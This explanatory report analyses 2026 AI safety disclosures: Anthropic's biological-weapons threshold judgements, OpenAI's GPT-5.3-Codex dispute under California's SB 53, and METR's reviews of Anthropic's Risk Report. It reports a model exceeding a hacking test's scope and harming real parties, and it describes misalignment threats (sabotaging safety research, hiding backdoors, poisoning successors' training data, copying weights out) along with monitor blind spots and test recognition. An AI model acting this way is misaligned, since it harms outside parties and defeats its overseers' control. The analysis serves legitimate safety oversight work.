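The introduction doesn't call the card a transparency report, though, and the law doesn't require it to, so readers have to infer from the contents that the card is one. The November card is probably the same, since Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards at length, found no meaningful changes in its opening section (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Readers also have to work out which standing document contains the rule for biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models under both the Frontier Compliance Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of commitments on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a justification for the new threshold would depend on whether the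 Frontier Compliance Framework also contains it.

A card can also change after release. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publishing it in April, partly to remove a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. OpenAI (2026) added material to its card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 and 29 September, including results from updated alignment tests. Both companies dated their changes, so readers can tell which results were published with the model and which were added later.

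### Two thresholds and four verdicts

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing *novel* weapons.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It decided that neither these three models nor Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2.

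| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's account of why the model fell short of CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but a much less clear judgement than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Falls short of replacing rare experts; held with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Good at literature review and computation, but poor at judging novelty and which details matter |

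In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, even though it wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model that Anthropic places below CB-2 could therefore give a state laboratory or a rich terrorist group a good deal of help, as long as the group or laboratory still needed its own experts.

By September the model had become more capable, but Anthropic's stated doubt had gone from "much less clear" to "some uncertainty". The company revised the threshold in August, which might explain the change. Later tests might also have been more informative, or the company may just have chosen different words. The summaries at the front of the two cards don't show which explanation is right, so a reader can't tell from them whether Mythos 5.1 was closer to the threshold than Mythos 5 or further from it.

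Of these summaries, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 links evidence to verdict most clearly. After pointing to weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 and that Opus 5.5 still had, the company writes: "These failure modes limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise." One of the two tests for whether a statement is formulaic suggests that this one is not, because it would be false if the model had overcome the weaknesses. The statement does less well on the other test, because it would be just as true of Mythos 5.1.

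The argument for Opus 5.5 also depends on the argument for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had misjudged Mythos 5.1, it would repeat the mistake by concluding that Opus 5.5 was much the same.

### Which tests carry the conclusion

The results for Mythos Preview show why a list of scores doesn't produce a verdict by itself. *Section 2*, a web summary of the risk evaluations in the April card, gives these figures:

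| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology uplift trial, in which people worked with the model's help | 4.3 critical failures on average; no complete protocols | 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5 |
| Plans for a catastrophic biological scenario | None judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | |
| Two long-form virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | A benchmark of 0.80 |
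| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | 0.221 for experts |
| DNA design | Sequences that assembled or that evaded screening, but not reliably both | |
| Predicting what a biological sequence does | Mean above the 75th percentile of top US specialists | |

The model scored about 2.6 times as high as the experts on the virology questions and passed the benchmark on both long-form tasks. But in the trial, people working with it still made several critical mistakes each, and none produced a complete protocol. Depending on which results they give more weight, readers could conclude that the model was already better than an expert or that it couldn't help a novice complete the work.

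The trial figures also need uncertainty ranges. The average number of critical failures was a full point higher for people working with Opus 4.6 than for those working with the older Opus 4.5. Either the newer model was worse at this, or chance and differences between participants can shift the averages by about a point. If they can, the 1.3-point improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is much less impressive than it looks.

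*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the determination relied mainly on human trials. It agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2. Its main criticism is that this conclusion depends on subjective judgements by very few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one of those three was unusually sceptical or impressed, that could have shifted the overall finding, and readers would need the individual ratings to check.

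Automated tests could serve as a check on the experts, but the review found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since at least 28 May. It also questions whether one existing test, in which the model analyses and designs sequences of RNA (a molecule related to DNA), draws out what the model can do. Human participants get two to three hours, while the model gets two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

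The review prices those tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours of human work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The review estimates a ratio of 2 to 10, perhaps because it also counts the cost of the processor. The comparison matters because models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so $300 would buy 7.5 million tokens and $750 nearly 19 million.

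This doesn't prove that the score was too low, because the extra tokens might have made no difference. Anthropic could find out by running the test at several token budgets and publishing the score at each, as the review recommends. If the score had levelled off by one million tokens, a small allowance for elicitation would be enough.

### The November judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The card's account of the biology trials, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, makes it possible to set out the company's argument as five steps:

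1. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require.
2. Teams using Mythos 5.2 wrote reports on difficult scientific tasks, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
3. The model cites literature that is only loosely relevant, overestimates how new small variations are, and misjudges which technical details matter.
4. A model with these weaknesses can't functionally replace the experts.
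5. If the model could replace them, these trials would have revealed it.

Steps 1 to 3 are public. Steps 4 and 5 are judgements, and the verdict depends on both of them.

#### Whether the weaknesses are disqualifying

Some of the results support step 4. The best report came from a team of experts on phages, viruses that infect bacteria. If the model could stand in for an expert, a team without specialists should have been able to do about as well, so this result is some evidence in Anthropic's favor. But it is only one report, and how much it shows depends on how far behind the others were.

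Other results, however, suggest that Mythos 5.2 sped up the teams' work considerably. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. In the phage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and 14 of 16 said the same in a second scenario about rare-earth metals. Sixteen hours is two working days, so on the graders' estimate the model made the teams roughly seven times faster.

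Those numbers are less certain than they look. A result of 13 out of 16 people is compatible with a true share from about 57% to 93%, using a standard 95% interval, and the range should be wider because people in the same team influence each other. The graders and participants were also guessing what would have happened without the model, which a control group working without it would have measured directly.

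How much the time saving matters depends on what the threshold means. Anthropic's wording requires the model to *replace* rare experts. A tool that lets one expert do the work of seven doesn't replace that expert, so the 15 days would hardly count. But the outside review of Mythos 5.1 says the same assessment tests whether a model can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers. On that reading, a sevenfold gain in speed nearly meets the threshold by itself, and only the low feasibility scores keep the model below it.

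The choice between the two readings is a value judgement as well as a technical one. A group that already has a capable virologist gains much more from a model that speeds up that person's work than from one that could replace them, while a group without a virologist needs the replacement. Anthropic's wording prioritizes the risk from groups without a virologist.

#### Whether the trials would have revealed more

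The teams reported "significant operational issues" that came from the products and tools around the model, not necessarily from its own abilities. This is a problem for step 5. If a team lost several hours to broken tools, its report reflects the tools as well as the model, and a determined attacker could fix the tools. The company would need a safety margin to cover the difference.

If the feasibility limit had been 5 out of 10, a best score of 3 would still be below it after adding back one point lost to the tool problems, but not after adding back two. The card passages that Mowshowitz quotes contain neither a limit nor an estimate of the points lost, so readers can't do this calculation with the real figures.

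Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in general terms. He writes that the numbers went up but not enough to trigger the threshold, and that "we need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. In his view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data on such questions and then decides by feel. He says this usually leads to good decisions, and he agrees with this one.

Anthropic could have answered him by adding one sentence saying, for example, that it would treat a model as having reached CB-2 if any team without specialists scored 6 or more for feasibility. The best score, 3, would then have been clearly below the threshold, and outsiders could have argued about whether 6 was the right number.

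#### A sudden advance

Mowshowitz also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump before it happened. Each model has been a modest improvement on the one before, but he expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the failures that now hold these models back.

A simple invented calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a project needs five steps to succeed, and a team using the model has a 90% chance at four of them but only a 5% chance at the fifth, which is judging whether a new design is worth pursuing. The chance of completing the project is

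0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 3%

Now suppose the next model raises each of the four easier steps to 95%. Testers would see a real improvement in their scores, but the overall chance would rise only to about 4%. If somebody instead finds a technique that raises the fifth step to 90%, such as having a second model criticise every design, the overall chance on the original figures jumps from 3% to 59% without a new model. A test of the finished project would have shown almost nothing beforehand.

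*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another post on LessWrong, proposes a remedy that fits this problem. Companies would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. In the invented example, testers would track the fifth step separately, and a rise from 5% to 20% would set off a warning while the overall chance was still about 13%. Testers would still need to try the new technique themselves, because a bottleneck test that left out the second model would also miss the jump.

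Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 was close to such a jump. Mowshowitz thinks there is only a small chance that this improvement caused one, but he objects to relying on the same method for later models.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations itself. It adds that outside evaluators also test versions of its models, and that their input contributes to its findings on systemic risks and its launch decisions.

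Readers can't tell from that general statement whether outsiders assessed the risk from biological weapons, and for Mythos 5.1 they may not have. The outside review found that Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. For chemical and biological weapons, it found no disclosed outside assessment and no sign that the company was working towards one for its system cards. The reviewers called this "highly concerning" because Anthropic's finding relied so heavily on subjective evidence and the company was less confident than before.

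The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics was also involved in one of the Mythos Preview tests, on predicting what biological sequences do. But a firm that helps with a test doesn't necessarily check the developer's conclusions. That would require someone independent to see the unpublished ratings and ask questions about them. The reviewers suggest this as a minimum and cite SecureBio's assessment of a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example.

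If no outsider assessed the biology finding, Anthropic could meet SB 53's requirement on third-party evaluators by saying so. That disclosure would be unflattering, but more informative than a general description of outside testing.

### Safeguards for a model above the lower threshold

Anthropic treats these models as able to help people with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon (CB-1). California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with such weapons, whether known or novel, so the models' falling short of CB-2 doesn't explain why Anthropic could release them. Releasing them despite the CB-1 finding arguably needs the most justification, which for Fable depends on the filters.

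According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic changed those filters in August so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work. The filters still blocked work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

The 85% figure alone doesn't show how the risk changed. A filter might block 1,000 requests a day, 990 of them harmless and 10 dangerous. If the company removes 850 blocks, all on harmless requests, the filter still catches all 10 dangerous ones. If it instead removes 85% of the blocks on each kind of request, 8 or 9 of the dangerous ones get through. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the share of dangerous requests that the filter stopped before and after the change.

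The change also makes a sentence in the summary of the 5.1 card ambiguous. Anthropic writes there that it is deploying Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but Fable 5 had by then used two settings, the June launch setting and a looser one from August. The summary doesn't specify which one Anthropic meant, although the argument for releasing a CB-1 model to the general public depends on which safeguards are in place.

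Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody outside the company would notice. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In the same report, the company downgraded its February verdict, a good example of a developer reopening a finding in public. The downgrade suggests that the February verdict had relied on protections that were not fully in place.

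SB 53 might not have required a transparency report for this use of the model, because its exception for developers and evaluators could well cover contractors who rate answers to improve a model. A release justification could then be accurate about customers but omit hundreds of thousands of unfiltered conversations a day.

Mythos raises a different problem because Anthropic deliberately relaxes the biology filters for organisations it has vetted through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had expanded shortly before releasing Mythos 5.2. For these users, the company's case depends more on choosing the right people and on the model staying below CB-2. If the CB-2 judgement were wrong, filters would still give the public version some protection, but a malicious employee at a vetted laboratory would face fewer of them. In its October report on biological risk, GovAI ranks evaluating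 such trusted access programmes first among five priorities.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 in response to both CB-1 and CB-2, although the company found that the model had reached only CB-1. This caution is probably sensible given how unclear the June judgement was, but it makes the release decision harder to reconstruct. Because Anthropic already applies precautions meant for novel weapons, readers can't tell what it would have done differently if it had found that the model reached CB-2. It might have kept Mythos from outside laboratories, delayed both versions, or changed very little.

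### How the judgement scores

The grades below are this report's interpretation of the November judgement. They are based on the trial results Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's announcement, and the parts of Anthropic's earlier documents that still seem to apply, so a detail elsewhere in the card could raise a grade.

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed beforehand | Present | Anthropic updated the CB-2 threshold in August, about 12 weeks before the release |
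| Result with its uncertainty | Partial | Scores, counts and estimates, but no ranges |
| Step from result to criterion | Partial | Named weaknesses, but no rule for when they stop being disqualifying |
| Weight of the safety margin and safeguards | Partial | Filters and vetting, but no allowance for the tool problems in the trials |
| Who decided, and on what advice | Partial | A general process for outside input, but no named role or record of disagreement |
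| What would reopen the decision | Partial | Overcoming the weaknesses, but no score or event that would prove it |

The one "present" rating is somewhat generous. The threshold came before the results, which is all the item requires. But people could disagree about whether the same trial showed a model "functionally replacing" an expert, so this threshold constrained Anthropic less than a score fixed in advance would have.

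Mowshowitz writes only that "Anthropic decides", and the company's summaries use "we", so it is unclear which people made the decision. It would also help to know whether any of the experts consulted on Mythos 5.1 disagreed with the verdict, since fewer than ten of them may have supplied the most important evidence. A split among so few people would be a strong reason for a wider margin.

In the four judgements from June to November, readers can usually find the name of the threshold, a plain verdict and some admission of doubt or weakness. These admissions are valuable. One company wrote that its model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which it wouldn't have done if it had only wanted to reassure people. The number that would have changed the verdict and the size of any safety margin are much harder to find.

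Anthropic's explanations now show much more of why it believes its models can't replace an expert, but readers still can't work out how good a model would have to be before the company changed its mind. In the June summary, Anthropic admitted that the judgement was unclear but gave no reason for it. On 1 September it identified rare expert talent as the limiting factor, and three weeks later it based its judgement of Opus 5.5 on particular weaknesses. The November card describes those weaknesses in detail and compares the time saved with the figure for the previous model.

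## Two justifications that outsiders tested

In 2026, outsiders publicly tested the safety reasoning of two developers. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The watchdog worked from public documents, while METR read a fuller version of Anthropic's argument than the public received.

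### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying severe risks. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level and was treating it as high anyway.

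OpenAI did add safeguards because of the rating. It delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale, and limited the riskiest security uses to vetted professionals, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. Those measures protect against people misusing the model, but the watchdog, the nonprofit Midas Project, complained about safeguards against the model's own behavior. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special protection in case a model with high cyber risk deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Midas alleged that OpenAI hadn't put this protection in place before the release. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

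Midas thought the framework required these safeguards for any model rated high in cybersecurity. OpenAI thought it required them only if such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The two readings differ only for a model that is rated high in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy, and OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model.

OpenAI had given this reason on release day, writing in the system card that the extra safeguards apply when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It later told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used the card to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

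Whether OpenAI properly justified leaving out the safeguards depends partly on timing. Midas argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. A reader of the card can see how the decision follows from OpenAI's interpretation of the rule, but can't tell whether OpenAI interpreted it that way before it knew the model's rating. The criterion would be only partly present on the six-item test.

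The timing may also matter legally, because SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes to a framework. OpenAI arguably had to publish one if its clarification narrowed the rule, but not if the clarification only explained what the rule had always meant.

#### Whether the model could work alone

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company could leave out the safeguards only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, which measure something related when the ability itself is hard to test. Internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the finding. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

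OpenAI therefore treated two uncertain findings in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but assumed that it fell short on autonomy without a definitive test. This could be consistent if the cyber results were close to the threshold and the autonomy results were far below it. A reader would need the proxy scores and the level that would have counted as autonomy to check this, but OpenAI's statement to Fortune included neither.

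Midas argued that OpenAI couldn't prove its finding that the new model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The benchmark results are weaker evidence than they sound, because they show how a model ranks against others and not how long it can work alone. If long-range autonomy means running a project for a week, a model that can manage only a day could lead every benchmark and still lack it. A stated threshold, such as 40 hours of unsupervised work, would let outsiders check whether a model has it.

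#### No public ruling, and a second complaint

No authority seems to have said publicly which reading was right. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI maintains that it complied.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September, Midas was alleging at least three breaches of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and committed to assigning risk tiers to each new model. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that didn't mention the tiers. It did assess both models under its Preparedness Framework, but Midas pointed out that this framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document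 explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements.

Outsiders had less to test here than in February, when Midas and Calvin could dispute OpenAI's reason for leaving out the Codex safeguards. OpenAI's reply about the tiers doesn't explain why they are missing. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, which might keep the promise in its framework. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of the results of risk assessments made under that framework, and a tier seems to be one of the main results.

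Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and that the law only requires them to follow those rules. So if OpenAI's rules are unclear, the law has no other standard for judging the release.

### Anthropic's argument for low misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is much closer to a safety case than anything in the Codex dispute. Anthropic published the 186-page report on 14 August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One part covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

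The report assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, rather than justifying a particular release. It focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic mainly worries that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. The report describes eight ways this might happen. For example, a model could deliberately do poor safety research, hide a backdoor in code, poison the training data of its successors, or copy its own weights out of the company.

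Anthropic builds its argument from eight claims, which in plain terms are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably couldn't undermine oversight without leaving evidence.
2. Anthropic has seen some misaligned behaviour, but the expected harm from the kinds it knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
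4. Severe misalignment could also appear only in certain contexts. The expected harm from undiscovered cases of this is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did lead towards a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably prevent the harm.
6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from a model with undiscovered general misalignment.
7. Its list of threats is good enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

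Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is roughly the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it could do and the chance that nobody stops it. The argument can hold even if one factor is high. For instance, misaligned behaviour that Anthropic has already observed certainly exists, so the company relies on low expected harm and on its ability to intervene. It is much less sure that it could intervene against undiscovered general misalignment, so it relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

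It gives four reasons for thinking so. Earlier models with similar training showed nothing of the kind. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to spot. The training process seems unlikely to produce misalignment that appears only after deployment. And the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted behaviour, found no severe general misalignment.

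Most of this evidence is an absence of bad findings, so its value depends on whether Anthropic would have noticed a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is severely misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they would catch a misaligned model nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If they would catch it only three times out of ten, the same clean result leaves

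(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

These numbers are invented, but they show why the claim about covert capabilities is so important. If a model can hide its intentions, every clean result is weaker evidence that it is safe.

Anthropic acknowledges this. It lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. METR (2026) had already raised test recognition in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which weakens the alignment assessment.

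The evidence about known misalignment also had a gap. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic admitted in its August Risk Report that it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

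Nine of 43 is 21%, but the rate could be far lower in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. Even so, a reader in August could see that Anthropic had judged harm from known misalignment to be low without examining a serious recent case.

### Where METR agreed and where it didn't

METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

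METR's reason overlaps with part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is partly about what the models can't do, and Anthropic also argues that a model with context-dependent misalignment would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe. METR doubted other parts of the argument, namely the evidence that the models were unlikely to be severely misaligned and the evidence that Anthropic would stop them if they were.

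METR found that the evidence couldn't support a confident conclusion, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It did not show that these premises were false, and it did not conclude that Mythos 5 was severely misaligned or that Anthropic's safeguards would fail.

That second doubt is perhaps more serious. Anthropic's claims are far too specific to be formulaic, but if its methods would also have produced a "low" rating for a more dangerous model, readers can learn much less from the rating than they would expect from 186 pages of argument.

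The reason also affects how long the conclusion holds. If the models were safe because training had given them good aims, a successor trained similarly might be safe too, whereas an argument that they weren't capable enough to be dangerous weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 when METR's review came out, so METR's agreement about the July models didn't automatically apply to the newer ones.

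Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They conducted it before Anthropic agreed to place evaluators inside its offices, and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. The veto still makes the arrangement less reassuring, because Anthropic might have blocked a harsher review.

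### Evidence that the public didn't see

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is directly relevant to the claim that the company would probably prevent harm.

For most threats from internal use, Anthropic supports that claim with a four-step argument. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause harm. Many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors the model. The company would probably detect at least one, and would then probably stop the harm.

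The strength of the monitoring makes a large difference to this chain. Suppose a model makes five attempts, each with a 90% chance of happening in a monitored place, and the monitor catches half of the attempts it covers. The chance of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 95%

If the monitor catches only one in ten, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 38%

Both results depend on the attempts being independent. If a model found a blind spot and used it every time, repeated attempts would give Anthropic hardly any extra chance to notice.

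A member of the public might have accepted the published evidence on monitoring and concluded that the risk was low. METR saw material that weakened that evidence but still reached the same conclusion, because METR relied mainly on the limits of the models. If METR is right, the public reader would have been right about the risk, but partly for a reason that was weaker than it seemed.

Anthropic may have had good reason to leave the examples out, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help somebody evade it. The public at least learned from METR's review that the examples made the monitoring look weaker, though not by how much.

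#### The speed of AI research

METR found a similar problem in the same Risk Report's section on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

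Anthropic sounded more certain in the public version than in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall gain could plausibly have been more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

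The public wording was accurate for the central estimate of 1.97, but it would have been equally accurate for an estimate of 1.2. Adding a safety margin of more than 0.03 to 1.97 takes it past 2. The invented example had the same problem, because "below the threshold" didn't show that the model had passed at 57% against a limit of 60%. The 1.97 figure comes from one indicator and isn't an overall estimate, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic had reached a factor of 2. But it explains why METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

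METR had much better access for this work than for the misalignment review, since Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data as well as the private report. But the public could check less of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

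METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain even with access to it. Outsiders can see that METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but they can't examine most of the evidence to decide who was right.

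### Which documents the law required

SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a safety framework and a transparency report, and the GPT-5.3-Codex system card could serve as the report. The law didn't require OpenAI to answer Midas publicly.

Midas based its February complaint on the Preparedness Framework, which it treated as legally binding under SB 53. Since May, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework, so a similar complaint about a newer model might fail if the disputed promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

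Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code required Anthropic to publish its Risk Report. California requires only confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Under the Code, Anthropic should have given the AI Office a justification covering loss of control for Mythos 5, but not for Model 2, which it hadn't put on the market. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early version of the Risk Report, written as practice for possible obligations under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy.

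METR's reviews of the Risk Report were voluntary too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal more than it had to. He also notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an external review but hadn't.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended having the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Most of the misalignment argument concerns models that Anthropic uses internally. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could probably shorten that argument, or stop publishing it, without breaking SB 53.

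## Whether the laws changed what companies wrote

Anthropic published its 186-page Risk Report although neither law required it, so a long and detailed document doesn't prove that the laws work. To credit the laws with what companies now write, someone would have to establish three things:

1. Companies' documents became fuller after the duties began.
2. They became fuller than the earlier voluntary trend would have made them.
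3. The additions are in the items that the laws name.

Signatories to the EU Code file their Model Reports confidentially, so the comparison has to rely on public frameworks and system cards. These are better evidence of SB 53's influence than of the Code's.

### Fuller documents, mostly at one company

In July 2025, just before the EU duties began, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compiled a table of the dangerous abilities that seven companies had tested for. A similar table in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Both tables cite the pages on which each company reported its tests. Counting the pages on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research gives a rough measure of change:

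| Company | Pages in 2025 | Pages in the 2026 index | Overall grade, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 33 (Claude Opus 4) | 34 (Claude Opus 4.7) | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | 17 (o3) | 17 (GPT-5.5) | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | 8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | C to C |
| Meta | 1 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 56 (Muse Spark) | D to D+ |
| xAI | No card (Grok 3) | 2 (Grok 4.1) | D to F |

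The three companies that already published long accounts kept them at about the same length. Meta's account grew from one page to 56, although the 56 pages include its tests for loss of control, which it reported together with AI research. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned expert testing for weapons and cyberattacks but gave no results, while for Muse Spark it gave results, comparisons with other models and a risk level for each danger.

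Page counts don't measure changes in the reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI didn't explain why o3 fell just short of its high-risk threshold for biology. It placed GPT-5.5 below its highest level, "Critical", partly because the model stayed under numerical limits, set in advance, on the most relevant tests. This is an improvement, though the number of pages stayed the same. By contrast, the card for Claude Opus 4 included a human uplift trial, but the card for Opus 4.7 didn't. The institute's reviewers found no such trials for any company's flagship model. However, they treated Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's flagship, and Anthropic ran a trial on Mythos Preview in April.

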